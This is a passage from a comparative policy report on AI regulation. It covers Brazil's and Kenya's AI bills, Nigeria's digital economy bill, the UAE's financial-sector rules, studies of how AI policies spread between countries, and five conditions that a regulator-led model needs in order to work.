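| Kenya | Data Protection Commissioner, central bank, Communications Authority | Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 | A Senate committee has recommended dropping it |
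| Nigeria | Technology agency (NITDA), Data Protection Commission, central bank | National Digital Economy and e-Governance Bill | At third reading in July 2026 |
| UAE | Central bank, data protection commissioner of Dubai's financial centre | Regulation 10 of the financial centre; a national AI charter | The regulation has bound companies in the centre since 2023; the charter is advisory |

### Brazil: binding rules with a coordinator

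Brazil's bill sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does. It would ban a few uses, such as public authorities scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and lists others as high-risk, including recruitment, school admissions and some medical diagnosis. Companies that develop or use a high-risk system would have to assess its effect on people's rights, test it for bias, keep records and arrange human oversight. Anyone affected by the system could demand an explanation, challenge the result and ask for a person to review it.

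The plan for enforcement is closer to Britain's. Each sector regulator would oversee AI in its own field. Anvisa, for example, would check software that reads X-rays, and the central bank would check the AI that banks use. The ANPD would coordinate the regulators, write general rules, and have full powers over any activity without its own regulator.

That last provision would fill the gap in the British recruitment example. The ANPD could investigate both the supermarket and the vendor of its software. The maximum fine would be 50 million reais (roughly US$9 million) per breach or 2% of the corporate group's Brazilian revenue.

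In July 2024 the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI or face a daily fine. Meta resumed about two months later, after agreeing to inform its users and make it easier for them to object. The ANPD could act without an AI law because the case concerned personal data. It would find it harder to act against a biased recruitment tool. Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of a fully automated decision, but in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a requirement that a human carry out the review, so an employer could use one program to check another's decision.

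The ANPD's ability to coordinate a dozen or so regulators is less certain. It has been small for a country of more than 200 million people. In September 2025 the government made it a full regulatory agency and provided for 200 new specialist posts, but also made it responsible for enforcing a new law on children's online safety. The central bank is older, richer and used to acting alone, and it may not welcome direction from a junior body.

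The bill has moved slowly since the Senate vote. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported in June that Hugo Motta, president of the Chamber of Deputies, was delaying the vote because he wanted an agreement with the Senate first. Deputies were also still drafting their version. By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

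The election campaign itself had binding AI rules. Brazil's electoral court regulates campaigns, and in 2024 it banned deepfakes in them and required labels on other AI-generated material. Startupi called the court's demands for 2026 immediate and severe. The best argument for the regulator-led model in Brazil is that an existing institution with a clear remit and real penalties could act while Congress was still negotiating. However, the court's rules protect voters and don't help people affected by AI in other settings, such as job applicants.

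Deputies have also advanced narrower bills. The Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of consumers who deal with AI, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination. The committee also approved a bill that would apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. If Congress passed only these bills, Brazilians would gain some of the main bill's rights without its system for dividing enforcement between regulators.

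### Kenya: one senator's bill

Kenya's Data Protection Commissioner enforces a 2019 law that gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made entirely by software. In 2023 the commissioner fined a digital lender almost 3 million shillings (about US$20,000) for sending threatening messages to people it had found in borrowers' phone contacts. In 2025 the High Court ordered Worldcoin, which had offered Kenyans cryptocurrency for scans of their eyes, to delete the scans under the commissioner's supervision. Kenya can therefore use its existing law against a foreign technology company over its handling of personal data.

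Lending apps show the limits of that law. An app may decide in seconds whether to lend, using an applicant's payment history, contacts and type of phone. The central bank licenses these lenders, but a University of Nairobi (2026) analysis arguing for an AI law pointed out that the bank's 2022 regulations acknowledge lending by algorithm without regulating how the algorithm decides. A woman whom the app refuses can ask the lender to reconsider, but the regulations do not require the lender to check whether its model treats women worse than men.

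In early 2026 a petition to the High Court argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. The court issued an order in response on 6 February, according to iAfrica. Thirteen days later Senator Karen Nyamu published an AI bill, which was her own proposal rather than the government's.

The bill would create an AI Commissioner with powers to inspect premises and systems, demand information, summon witnesses and impose fines. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) describes four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal. Providers and deployers of high-risk AI would have to assess its risks and its effect on human rights before using it, explain how it reaches decisions, and keep documents about its data. Public bodies, including county governments, would have to comply too.

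Kenya's bill is in some ways stricter than the EU's AI Act, because it covers systems in whole critical sectors, including agriculture, education and finance, whereas the EU lists particular uses as high-risk. If a start-up in Nakuru adapted a free model to recognise crop diseases from farmers' photographs, the EU's high-risk rules probably wouldn't apply to the app, but in Kenya it could be subject to all the duties above. The start-up would also have to store the system's inputs and outputs for five years, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine*.

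Using a high-risk system without the required assessment would be a crime, punishable by a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about US$39,000), two years in prison, or both. Directors who knew of the offence and did not take proper care to prevent it would also be guilty. Providers whose AI affects employment would have to assess how many jobs might be lost and help retrain workers. Skipping that assessment would carry the same maximum penalty.

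The commissioner could delegate any power to a regulator created by statute, such as the central bank, so the bill allowed a regulator-led system only if the commissioner chose one. Brazil's bill gives sector regulators their role from the start. According to the Parliament of Kenya's digest, the new office would get its money from Parliament, its own income, and grants and donations. An office that relied on donations might find it hard to investigate its donors.

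The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October, objecting that heavy fines, criminal liability and continuous paperwork would push local developers out of a young market (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). Many Kenyan AI companies are start-ups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health or lending and have no compliance staff. In December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported the committee's view that legislation should wait for a national policy.

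Some analysts instead complained that the bill was too weak. According to Mwanaspoti's *Why gaps in AI Bill could expose Kenya to data exploitation risks*, they saw gaps on liability, local relevance and Kenya's control over its own data. Both criticisms can be right, because the draft was hard on a small company in Nakuru but did little about a large foreign one that trains its models on Kenyan data.

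The government may still introduce its own bill. In July it was planning a dedicated AI bill and tighter cybercrime law, according to *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026). But the government's priorities lie more with growth. The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026) aims to make the country a regional leader in AI research and use, and puts infrastructure, data and training alongside governance and ethics.

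### Nigeria: a technology agency in the lead

AlgeriaTech's *The Regulatory Gap Africa Can No Longer Ignore* argues that responsibility for AI is fragmented, using the example of a lending app in Lagos. Such an app falls under several regulators at once. The central bank oversees financial technology, the Data Protection Commission covers personal data, the communications regulator covers networks, and the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) promotes and regulates information technology.

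Nigeria's regulators can act forcefully when the law is clear. In July 2024 the country's competition and consumer protection commission fined Meta US$220 million, mainly over how WhatsApp handled Nigerians' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine the following year. Some regulators in lower-income countries are therefore strong enough to confront a technology company.

People disagree about whether the law is clear about AI. In a June 2026 opinion article, allAfrica's *Nigeria*, Godwin Agaba Ochube argued that the 2023 data protection act governs what happens to data but largely fails to cover what AI systems do with it, including making biased decisions. This slightly overstates the gap, because the act gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes alone. But the right helps only people who know that software made the decision, and it does not require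 anyone to test the software before it is used.

The government responded with the National Digital Economy and e-Governance Bill, which the communications ministry proposed in 2024. Most of the bill deals with matters other than AI, such as giving electronic contracts and signatures the same force as paper ones and making ministries move their services online. The AI provisions would make NITDA the central authority over AI in the public and private sectors. According to IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, developers and deployers would have to keep their systems fair, secure and under human oversight, and take more precautions with systems that could do more harm.

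Providers of high-stakes AI in finance, public administration and surveillance would have to assess its impact every year. WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026) reported that the maximum fine would be 10 million naira (about US$7,000) or 2% of annual revenue, though only the percentage would matter for a large company.

Accounts differ on whether the bill sorts AI systems into risk categories. IAPP found that it does not and leaves the classification to NITDA's regulations. Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, told a conference in July that the bill has four or five categories, each with different requirements. The Senate has amended the text repeatedly, so the accounts may describe different versions. If NITDA does set the categories, companies will not know their main duties when the bill passes, a criticism also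 made of Canada's failed AI bill.

Another weakness is that NITDA would both promote the technology industry and regulate it. Critics objected to the same dual role for Canada's proposed commissioner. NITDA would also have to supervise AI in banks, where the central bank has more expertise.

The bill has fallen behind schedule. In January, WeeTracker expected it to become law by March. In July, Salisu said it was at its third reading, the last stage in the Senate, and would pass within weeks, according to THISDAYLIVE's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026).

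Meanwhile, the Senate passed a bill on 10 November that would let the central bank designate large financial technology companies as "systemically important" and supervise them more closely, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), a news report. Although the bill is not about AI, it would give the central bank more authority over companies that lend by algorithm, and it relies on supervisors who already know the industry. This could be at least as useful to the borrower in Lagos as NITDA's new powers.

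### Why the strict drafts came from countries with small AI industries

Schwab and colleagues count the Kenyan and Nigerian drafts among the most demanding for AI providers in the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, and note that Brazil is legislating ahead of several G7 members. These countries have much to gain from AI and few companies building it, yet they are proposing to regulate it more strictly than Canada or Japan.

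One reason is that countries could copy a complete law from the EU. Kenya's bill borrows heavily from it, according to TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026). A small drafting team can adapt a foreign statute in a few months. The British alternative needs a dozen capable regulators, and a country without them may find it easier to create one new office. Pritchett and colleagues' warning about copied institutions applies to such an office too.

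A country's experience with technology also affects its choice. TechTrendsKE's *Nigeria steps into AI regulation while much of Africa is still writing* attributes Nigeria's bill to growing discomfort with software that already affects credit, identity checks and public services. NITDA's director-general, Kashifu Abdullahi, wants to regulate AI before it becomes widespread, according to TV360 Nigeria's *Nigeria Government Moves to Regulate Artificial Intelligence With New Bill*. British ministers preferred to wait, but a government has less reason to wait if it has seen foreign companies collect its citizens' data before answering questions about it.

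Domestic politics also differ where few local companies build AI. Fewer people lobby against strict rules on building it, and legislators can expect much of the cost to fall on foreigners. In Kenya, that expectation no longer held once the committee considered the start-ups that adapt foreign models. Opposition came earlier in Brazil, which has a larger technology sector, and senators removed social networks' recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list before the Senate's vote.

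The contrast is smaller than it looks because it compares drafts in some countries with settled policy in others. Canada and Australia also drafted demanding rules and then abandoned them. If Kenya follows its committee's recommendation, it will have done the same in less than a year.

### The African Union's strategy

In July 2024 ministers of the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, endorsed a Continental AI Strategy for 2025 to 2030. It urges members to use AI for development in fields such as farming, health and education, to build skills and computing capacity, and to limit the risks. It also encourages them to apply and update existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, and to look for gaps that need new laws. This guidance is compatible with the British approach but does not rule out a law like the one Nyamu proposed.

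The strategy is not binding, and even a binding AU text can be slow to take effect. The AU's 2014 convention on cyber security and data protection took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force. As with the ASEAN guide, governments have to find the staff themselves.

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, found severe gaps in technical capacity, with just over a quarter of the states measured showing any concrete activity on AI safety. They wrote that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, although Kenya already belonged to the network of such institutes. They proposed a single institute for the continent, an annual forum under the African Union, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages.

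A shared institute is probably the most practical of these ideas. Few AU members could afford their own specialists to test large models, and the same test in Hausa or Kiswahili would be useful in several countries. An institute could also give African governments more influence. Schwab and colleagues point out that eleven countries outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI, and none was African.

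Segun and colleagues also warn about the state's own use of AI, which neither principles nor a new regulator deals with well. In Uganda, for example, activists objected to the police using facial recognition cameras, which the police said had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. A regulator that answers to the same government is unlikely to stop such use. Kenya's bill made it an offence for public bodies to misuse AI, but it let the president remove the commissioner on a minister's recommendation, on grounds including incompetence.

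### The United Arab Emirates: strong regulators in part of the economy

The UAE has the money that Kenya and Nigeria lack. It appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017, and its state-backed companies build models and data centres. But its national AI rules are advisory. A 2024 charter sets out 12 principles, including safety, privacy, human oversight and avoiding bias, and carries no penalties.

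Banks in the UAE face firmer rules. In 2021 the central bank and three other financial regulators issued joint guidelines on new technologies, including AI. Under these, a bank should make somebody accountable for its models, test them, and be able to explain their results. The guidelines are not law, but the central bank licenses the banks and can use its general powers if poor controls harm customers. A 2025 law extended its authority to technology companies that help provide licensed financial services, and raised the maximum fine to 1 billion dirhams (about US$270 million). Customers wrongly refused by a bank's software can complain to Sanadak, an ombudsman for banking and insurance. Shops and landlords have no comparable supervisor, as is also the case in Singapore.

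The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a district of Dubai with its own courts and its own civil and commercial law, goes further. Its data protection commissioner enforces a 2020 law, to which the DIFC added Regulation 10 in September 2023 to cover personal data that AI systems process. A company must tell people when it uses such a system and what the system is for, and must design it to be fair, transparent and secure. For high-risk processing, the company must also meet certification requirements and appoint an officer to oversee the system.

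Regulation 10 shows that a regulator-led system can impose binding AI duties without a new statute. The DIFC only had to extend a data protection law that already had a commissioner and fines. Britain's ICO issues guidance on AI under a similar law, but that guidance creates no new duties.

The protection depends on location, though. Suppose two employers use the same recruitment software, one inside the DIFC and the other just outside it. Regulation 10 requires the first to tell applicants about the software. The second comes under a federal data protection law that took effect in January 2022, but three years later the government had not issued the detailed regulations on which much of that law depends. The federal law also exempts government data.

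Regulators' independence is also a problem in the UAE. The chairman of G42, the country's best-known AI company, is the president's brother and national security adviser. The central bank can discipline a private lender, but it is hard to imagine a regulator publicly restricting G42, and the UAE has no elected parliament with the power to demand an explanation for inaction. Wealth and technical skill therefore do not guarantee that a regulator will challenge the most important companies.

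### Who argues for which model

Opponents of EU-style laws in poorer countries argue that these laws would overburden local companies and regulators. A risk assessment takes roughly as much work in Nairobi as in Paris, but the company paying for it may earn a hundredth as much. A new AI office would need the few specialists whom the central bank and data protection authority already struggle to hire. Most of the AI in these countries comes from foreign companies that their governments, in the words of Schwab and colleagues, cannot "license or tax", so strict duties may fall mainly on the local firms that adapt it. Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* reports that some Kenyan policy specialists called Nyamu's bill premature and too dependent on foreign models.

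The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that advises governments in Africa and elsewhere, urged leaders in the Global South in 2024 to design AI rules that suit their own economies and leave room for innovation. Its largest donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud computing and AI services to governments. The institute says donors do not decide its policies.

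The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), based in Washington, wants governments to regulate sectors instead of technologies and to enforce existing rules before writing new ones. ITIF's Center for Data Innovation produced the disputed estimate of the AI Act's cost to Europe. ITIF's supporters include large American technology companies, which would pay some of the cost of stricter laws. The American government promotes the same approach through the G20, and Brazil endorsed the G20's Carolina Principles.

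Supporters of binding law reply that the regulator-led model depends on institutions that many countries lack. Britain's principles are backed by older laws and tribunals. Where people have no such laws or cannot reach a tribunal, nobody has to follow the principles. The University of Nairobi's analysis makes this argument about lending apps, and Brazilian digital rights groups have campaigned for the AI bill on similar grounds.

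Supporters of stronger protections have sponsors too. Several of the Brazilian groups depend on grants from American foundations such as Ford. One of Segun's co-authors works for the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian state agency that funds much African research on AI policy. Britain helps fund that agency's African AI programme, so British aid supports researchers who want stronger protections than Britain has adopted. The EU promotes its rules abroad and pays for advice on digital policy in Africa and Latin America. None of these sponsors sells AI, so their interest is less direct than Oracle's or Google's, but EU companies benefit when other markets adopt rules those companies already follow.

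The cost argument is persuasive against the Kenyan bill as Nyamu drafted it, particularly its treatment of whole sectors as high-risk and its prison terms for missing paperwork. It is much weaker against binding rules in general, since a lender could use a spreadsheet to compare how often it refuses men and women, and telling applicants that software scored them costs almost nothing. The ANPD's order to Meta and Nigeria's fine also suggest that companies respond to regulators in these countries when the regulators have a law to enforce.

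The argument for protection also has a weakness, because a statute needs capable officials as much as principles do. A new commissioner in Nairobi with a dozen staff could not inspect every AI system in farming, health, education and finance. The central bank already licenses the lending apps, and could more easily require each app to report how often it refuses women and men who later prove able to repay. This would only require amending the 2022 lending regulations, so Kenya would not have to wait for the national AI policy.

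## What was transferred and what adoption requires

Kenya could make lending apps report their refusal rates without copying anyone's AI policy. But many governments have borrowed from abroad, and three studies comparing large numbers of official documents help to show what they borrowed.

### Three datasets

Schwab and colleagues focused on whether provisions were legally binding. They collected 101 laws, bills, guidelines and strategies from their twenty jurisdictions and found 382 provisions on general-purpose AI that dealt with risk assessment, testing, prohibitions or the reporting of serious incidents. Only 85 of these (22%) were in binding law, and more than half of those came from the EU and Brazil. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office had the power to act on what it found.

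Britain had 44 provisions, 12 of them binding. All 12 came from the Online Safety Act and from the Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026. None put a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

The study leaves out much of the law that the British model relies on. For example, it does not count an equality act that applies to any unfair recruitment method, because the act has no provisions on general-purpose AI. The figures understate the protection in countries with strong older laws. Schwab and colleagues also chose their jurisdictions for variety, so the 22% is not a global estimate. They studied what documents require, not what officials do. They acknowledge that they took some categories from the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU score well.

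The broadest source on national strategies is *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for strategies in 205 countries and territories and checked 74 national ones for particular goals, methods and principles. Support for research appeared in 71 and ethical use of AI in 68. Human rights appeared as a goal in only 23, and fewer than 30 focused on legislation or regulation.

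This method gives a single sentence about ethics the same weight as a funded programme. Faveri and Bhasin had to exclude 11 strategies that were not in English, and they did not test why governments made similar choices. The British white paper cannot have influenced 51 of the 74 strategies, because governments published them before 2023. Governments published the most strategies in 2019, the year the OECD adopted its principles.

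The third study, *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), examined 327 documents from four groups of countries: ASEAN, the African Union, the G20 and APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. The documents date from 2015 to 2024 and include press releases. The researchers, from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, used a language model to help identify themes and then checked the quotations by hand. All four groups shared ten themes, including skills, gender equality and climate policy.

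Turobov and colleagues argue that the groups show "functional equivalence", meaning that they pursue the same ends with different tools. To reduce bias, for example, APEC recommends testing rules in sandboxes, ASEAN asks companies to build safeguards into their systems, and the G20 wants training data from many languages and cultures.

The idea is a useful warning against judging a policy by its form, but documents cannot show that the tools work equally well. Testing a lender's software in a sandbox or training it on more varied data does not give customers a way to challenge a refusal. The groups also share members (Indonesia belongs to three of the four), so some of the agreement between them comes from the same governments signing several texts.

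### What spread widely and what spread little

Governments adopted statements of principle much more readily than ways of enforcing them. Nearly half of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found were recommendations, and most of those were not backed by a regulator's powers. Of the 136 provisions on testing and verification, 90 let organisations assess themselves, and most provisions that named a test did not define a passing result.

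Older institutions hold most of the enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI, and 48% could enforce rules. Of the 31 created specifically for AI, only four could, including one that exists only in Kenya's AI bill. A country that copies another's AI-specific body will therefore usually get one that can study AI without the power to penalise anyone.

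Rules on reporting serious incidents show the same weakness. Schwab and colleagues found 27 such provisions, but only three set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two of these are EU law, and the third covers Brazil's courts, which must report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours.

None of the three studies measured money, but the testing institutes' budgets suggest that it did not spread with the idea.

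Redress spread least of all. Das and Guha found that every public AI register they compared named each system and the organisation responsible for it, but only the American register had a space for explaining how to appeal a decision, and agencies often left it blank.

### Why similar texts do not prove borrowing

Countries that never looked at each other's policies may still have used the same source. The G20's 2019 principles, for example, were drawn from the OECD's, so a government that follows them is indirectly following the OECD. Even the most distinctive British principle, contestability and redress, is weak evidence of British influence, because Australia had listed contestability as a separate principle in 2019, four years before the British white paper.

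Das and Guha scored each pair of registers by dividing the number of fields that both contain by the number that appear in either. For example, two ten-field registers that share eight fields have twelve different fields between them, so they score 0.67.

Registers can be similar without copying, because anyone who lists government software needs a name, an owner and a description. Mexico's register scored 0.83 against a collection of European records, and there is no obvious reason why either would have copied the other. Chile's and Colombia's registers were the most similar pair, at 0.85, which looks like borrowing between neighbours but could also result from these shared needs.

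An unusual shared detail, such as the four headings that ASEAN took from Singapore's framework, is better evidence. So is a record of help from abroad. According to a 2024 APEC document quoted by Turobov and colleagues, Peru developed its AI strategies with support from South Korea and others. This establishes a connection but does not show which parts of Peru's policy came from South Korea.

### The financial sandbox as a precedent

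Britain has exported a regulatory idea before. In 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial technology, which let firms try a new product on a limited number of customers for a few months. The World Bank counted 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries by 2020. A later study found 199 sandboxes in 92 countries, including some for energy, telecoms and AI.

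The evidence on results is mixed. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms in the British sandbox raised about 15% more capital after entering, and that their chance of raising any rose by 50%. When Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan re-examined the scheme and allowed its effect to differ between groups of firms, the overall effect on participating firms was no longer statistically significant, although other fast-growing firms in the same line of business raised more. In a comparison of nine countries with sandboxes and nine without, those with sandboxes attracted more venture capital.

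All these studies measured investment, and none showed that customers were safer. Many governments had opened sandboxes before researchers had published much on the effects of the British one. They may have wanted to look innovative or to keep financial firms from moving elsewhere, and neither motive requires proof that a scheme works.

A sandbox also depends on the powers and mandate of the regulator that runs it. Firms join partly because the regulator can relax a rule or explain how it applies, so a body with no rules to enforce has little to offer them. Colombia's data protection authority, which had a law to enforce, used a sandbox to explore how AI developers could build in privacy from the start, and in 2024 it issued guidance on AI and personal data. Germany's financial regulator declined to run a sandbox because promoting innovation was not part of its legal mandate.

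Britain has since promoted the idea directly for AI. Its embassy in Mexico helped organise round tables on AI with Mexican legislators and regulators, which led to a report on sandboxes. A British Foreign Office fund paid for the project. This is a clear case of policy transfer, but the report does not give Mexican regulators new staff or powers.

### Learning, imitation and pressure

Governments that copied the British approach rarely seem to have done so because they knew it worked, since nobody has yet shown that it reduces harm. Officials have learned techniques from one another, such as how to run tests with the British institute's software, but events at home have had more effect on whether governments choose guidance or law. Australia, for instance, announced its frontier AI regulator after an OpenAI prototype entered part of a Medicare website.

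Emulation better explains the strategies and some of the institutes. Faveri and Bhasin found that African countries' strategies followed their regional strategy more closely than those of European or Nordic and Baltic countries followed theirs. They suggest that many African governments lack the staff to develop an AI policy alone and use the African Union's text as a template. This kind of copying saves work and need not be about prestige. They also warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts ethical language without matching commitments.

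In 59 of the 74 strategies, governments said they wanted to become leaders in AI, and ministers in countries including Canada and South Korea have argued that strict rules could put their companies at a disadvantage. This is good evidence that governments fear losing out to other countries, but it does not show that investors leave when AI rules become stricter.

American trade pressure has mostly concerned digital taxes and rules for online platforms. In June 2025 Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory against American companies. In a joint statement that November, South Korea promised that its platform rules would not discriminate against American companies.

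South Korea's AI Basic Act still took effect two months after that promise, and it requires large foreign providers to name a local representative. The effect may have been greater in Britain. The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed their AI bill to stay in line with the Trump administration.

Trade threats can therefore help explain why a government holds back from a binding law, but not why it would choose five principles or a testing institute. American officials promoted sector regulators more directly through a G20 text in 2026, but each member can apply it as it likes.

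The EU has the most influence over countries that want to join, because they must adopt the AI Act along with the rest of EU law. Elsewhere, its influence depends on persuasion and on drafters who find the Act's text useful. Borrowing that text can create opposition. A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government had closely modelled a revised AI bill on the Act, and that academics, businesses and civil society groups had all opposed the bill at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

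### Five conditions for adopting the model

A regulator-led model can adapt to the harms in each sector only if its regulators have suitable authority and resources, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out. The cases suggest five more specific conditions.

Regulators need legal powers over the companies that use AI. The best evidence comes from finance, where Schwab and colleagues found five AI documents from financial regulators or their advisers. None was a statute, but they judged 15 of the 21 provisions to be enforceable because most came from regulators that already supervised the firms. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next inspection. A Japanese expert similarly said that companies understand guidance from ministries to mean "obey".

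But existing powers keep their original limits when regulators apply them to AI. A rule written for fraud or data breaches applies only when one of these occurs. If a bank's software starts refusing reliable customers, it may cause neither, so the bank may not have to report the problem. Legislators therefore have to check that a regulator's powers cover the harm as well as the company.

Independence matters because AI regulators sometimes have to act against companies the government favours, or against the government itself. The United Arab Emirates could hire excellent engineers for its regulators and still find it hard to discipline a company as well connected as G42.

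Regulators also need technical staff, though some need more than others. A bank supervisor can compare loan refusal rates for men and women without knowing how to train a model. But someone in government needs to understand advanced models well enough to tell whether a developer's answers are true. Small countries could share such specialists, as African researchers have proposed.

A central team has to combine the regulators' information. Schwab and colleagues found that every incident-reporting duty requires one organisation to report on the systems it controls, and that no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions is responsible for combining those reports. Regulators could therefore miss a fault that one model causes in several sectors.

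Finally, people who suffer harm need a court or ombudsman they can afford to use, and enough information to know that they have grounds for complaint. If they cannot complain, regulators also lose one of their main sources of evidence.

Some of these conditions can partly make up for others. A country with few inspectors can rely more on complaints if going to court is cheap and quick. Independence is harder to replace, because a larger budget does not help a regulator that is afraid to open an investigation.

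The table applies the conditions to the countries described earlier. It lists the main strengths and weaknesses and does not rank the countries.

| Country | Conditions it largely meets | Conditions in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Independent regulators; strong powers in finance, data protection and online safety; expert testers | Coordination: no full study of gaps in the law. Redress: people rarely have the evidence to bring a case |
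| Singapore | Technical staff; a powerful financial regulator | Powers: the general AI frameworks are voluntary. Redress: no general right to challenge a decision by software |
| Vietnam | Powers to suspend or recall AI; compensation for harm from high-risk systems | Independence: regulators answer to a one-party government. Staff: enforcement has barely begun |
| Japan | Coordination: every ministry has a seat in the AI headquarters | Powers: the AI Promotion Act has no penalties. Redress: it gives individuals no new rights |
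| South Korea | Powers to suspend services; a right to question fully automated decisions | Independence: the ministry that enforces the AI law also promotes the industry. Coordination: overlapping regulators |
| India | Powers over banks and online platforms | Independence: the government can exempt its own agencies from data protection law. Redress: no general equality act |
| Australia | Independent regulators; broad discrimination law | Powers: the frontier regulator still needs legislation. Redress: no specific right to challenge an automated decision |
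| Canada | Independent regulators; human rights codes | Powers: no general AI law for private companies. Redress: rights depend on the province |
| Brazil | A data protection authority that has stopped a large company's use of data | Coordination: depends on a bill that has not passed. Staff: new posts, but new duties too |
| Kenya | A data protection commissioner and courts that have acted against companies | Powers: lending rules do not cover how software decides. Staff: no public record of the institute running a model |
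| Nigeria | Regulators willing to impose large fines | Independence: the proposed lead agency also promotes the industry. Coordination: several overlapping regulators |
| United Arab Emirates | Money; strong financial supervision; an ombudsman for bank and insurance customers | Independence: close ties between the state and AI companies. Redress: depends on the sector and location |

None of the twelve meets all five conditions. Financial regulators are among the strongest almost everywhere, which suggests that a government adopting the model should start with banks and insurers. Redress is the most common weakness, and it affects rich countries as well as poor ones.

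### Israel, Switzerland, New Zealand and Taiwan

Four other places have chosen versions of the same approach. Israel's government decided in 2023 to rely on sector regulators and non-binding guidance, with principles close to the OECD's. Schwab and colleagues describe how Israel's financial-crime authority avoided the problem of borrowed limits. Banks already had to report suspicious activity, and the authority told them this includes suspicions arising from deepfakes or generative AI. Israel also increased its privacy regulator's power to fine companies in 2025. Israel's approach is weakest in fields without such an active regulator, because the country has no binding rules for general-purpose AI.

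In February 2025 the Swiss government decided against a general AI law. It planned to ratify the Council of Europe's AI treaty, change sector laws where necessary, and have a draft ready by the end of 2026. Switzerland has capable regulators and courts, and its data protection law lets people request human review of fully automated decisions.

Switzerland has almost no rules of its own for general-purpose AI. Expert reviewers told Schwab and colleagues that it relies on the reach of the EU's AI Act, which Swiss companies must follow when they sell in the EU. This saves money, but the EU's AI Office has no duty to investigate harm that occurs only in Switzerland.

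New Zealand's 2025 strategy is close to the British model, with light-touch principles and no AI act. That year, its independent Privacy Commissioner issued a binding code on facial recognition and other uses of biometric data, which covers, for example, shops that scan customers' faces to look for known thieves. Enforcement is weak because fines under the Privacy Act stop at NZ$10,000, a trivial sum for a supermarket chain, although a tribunal can award a person up to NZ$350,000 in damages.

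Taiwan went further than Britain by putting its principles into law. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2025, sets seven principles and directs government bodies to act on them, but it contains no penalties for companies. Under a framework issued in 2026, sector authorities were asked to classify AI risks in fifteen fields. Taiwan's regulators therefore have a legal basis for considering AI principles, as some British regulators had requested for themselves in 2023.

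Taiwan lacked independent oversight of personal data in 2022, when its Constitutional Court gave the government three years to set it up. Schwab and colleagues also found no duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI.

### Whether a weak state would do better with a comprehensive law

Defenders of the regulator-led model argue that a country that fails most of the five conditions would find a comprehensive AI law even harder to run. Such a law needs the same inspectors and courts, plus officials who can decide which systems are high-risk, technical standards for companies to follow, and often independent assessors. The EU had to postpone much of its AI Act because standards and national authorities were late.

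South Africa's experience with data protection supports this argument. Parliament passed a comprehensive law in 2013, but companies did not have to comply until July 2021, and the regulator imposed its first fine in 2023. This took a decade even though South Africa has an established legal system and one of Africa's largest economies. The country has made even less progress on AI. Schwab and colleagues found no rules there on general-purpose AI, and the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

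The argument is right about administration, but some parts of a law work without an inspector. If a statute gives people a right to compensation, a court can enforce it even when the regulator does nothing. Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin to delete its eye scans under a data protection law, and could not have done so under voluntary principles. Many large companies will also follow a clear legal duty before anyone checks, because their lawyers and investors expect it.

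A short law enforced by existing bodies therefore suits a weak state better than a copy of the EU's AI Act or a list of principles. It could require companies to tell people when software makes an important decision about them, keep records that a court can demand, and pay for the harm they cause. These duties are easy to explain, and none requires officials to classify every AI system in the country. The strongest existing regulator, often the central bank, could add rules for its own sector.

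Governments can also rely on foreign regulators for enforcement. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal for countries to keep databases of serious incidents and share them with the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from a developer or have a model withdrawn from the European market. A small country's evidence could then lead to action against a company that the country cannot punish itself. But the partner with more resources usually chooses the priorities and methods. In the joint test of AI agents, for example, Singapore used its own methods to score Kenya's tasks.
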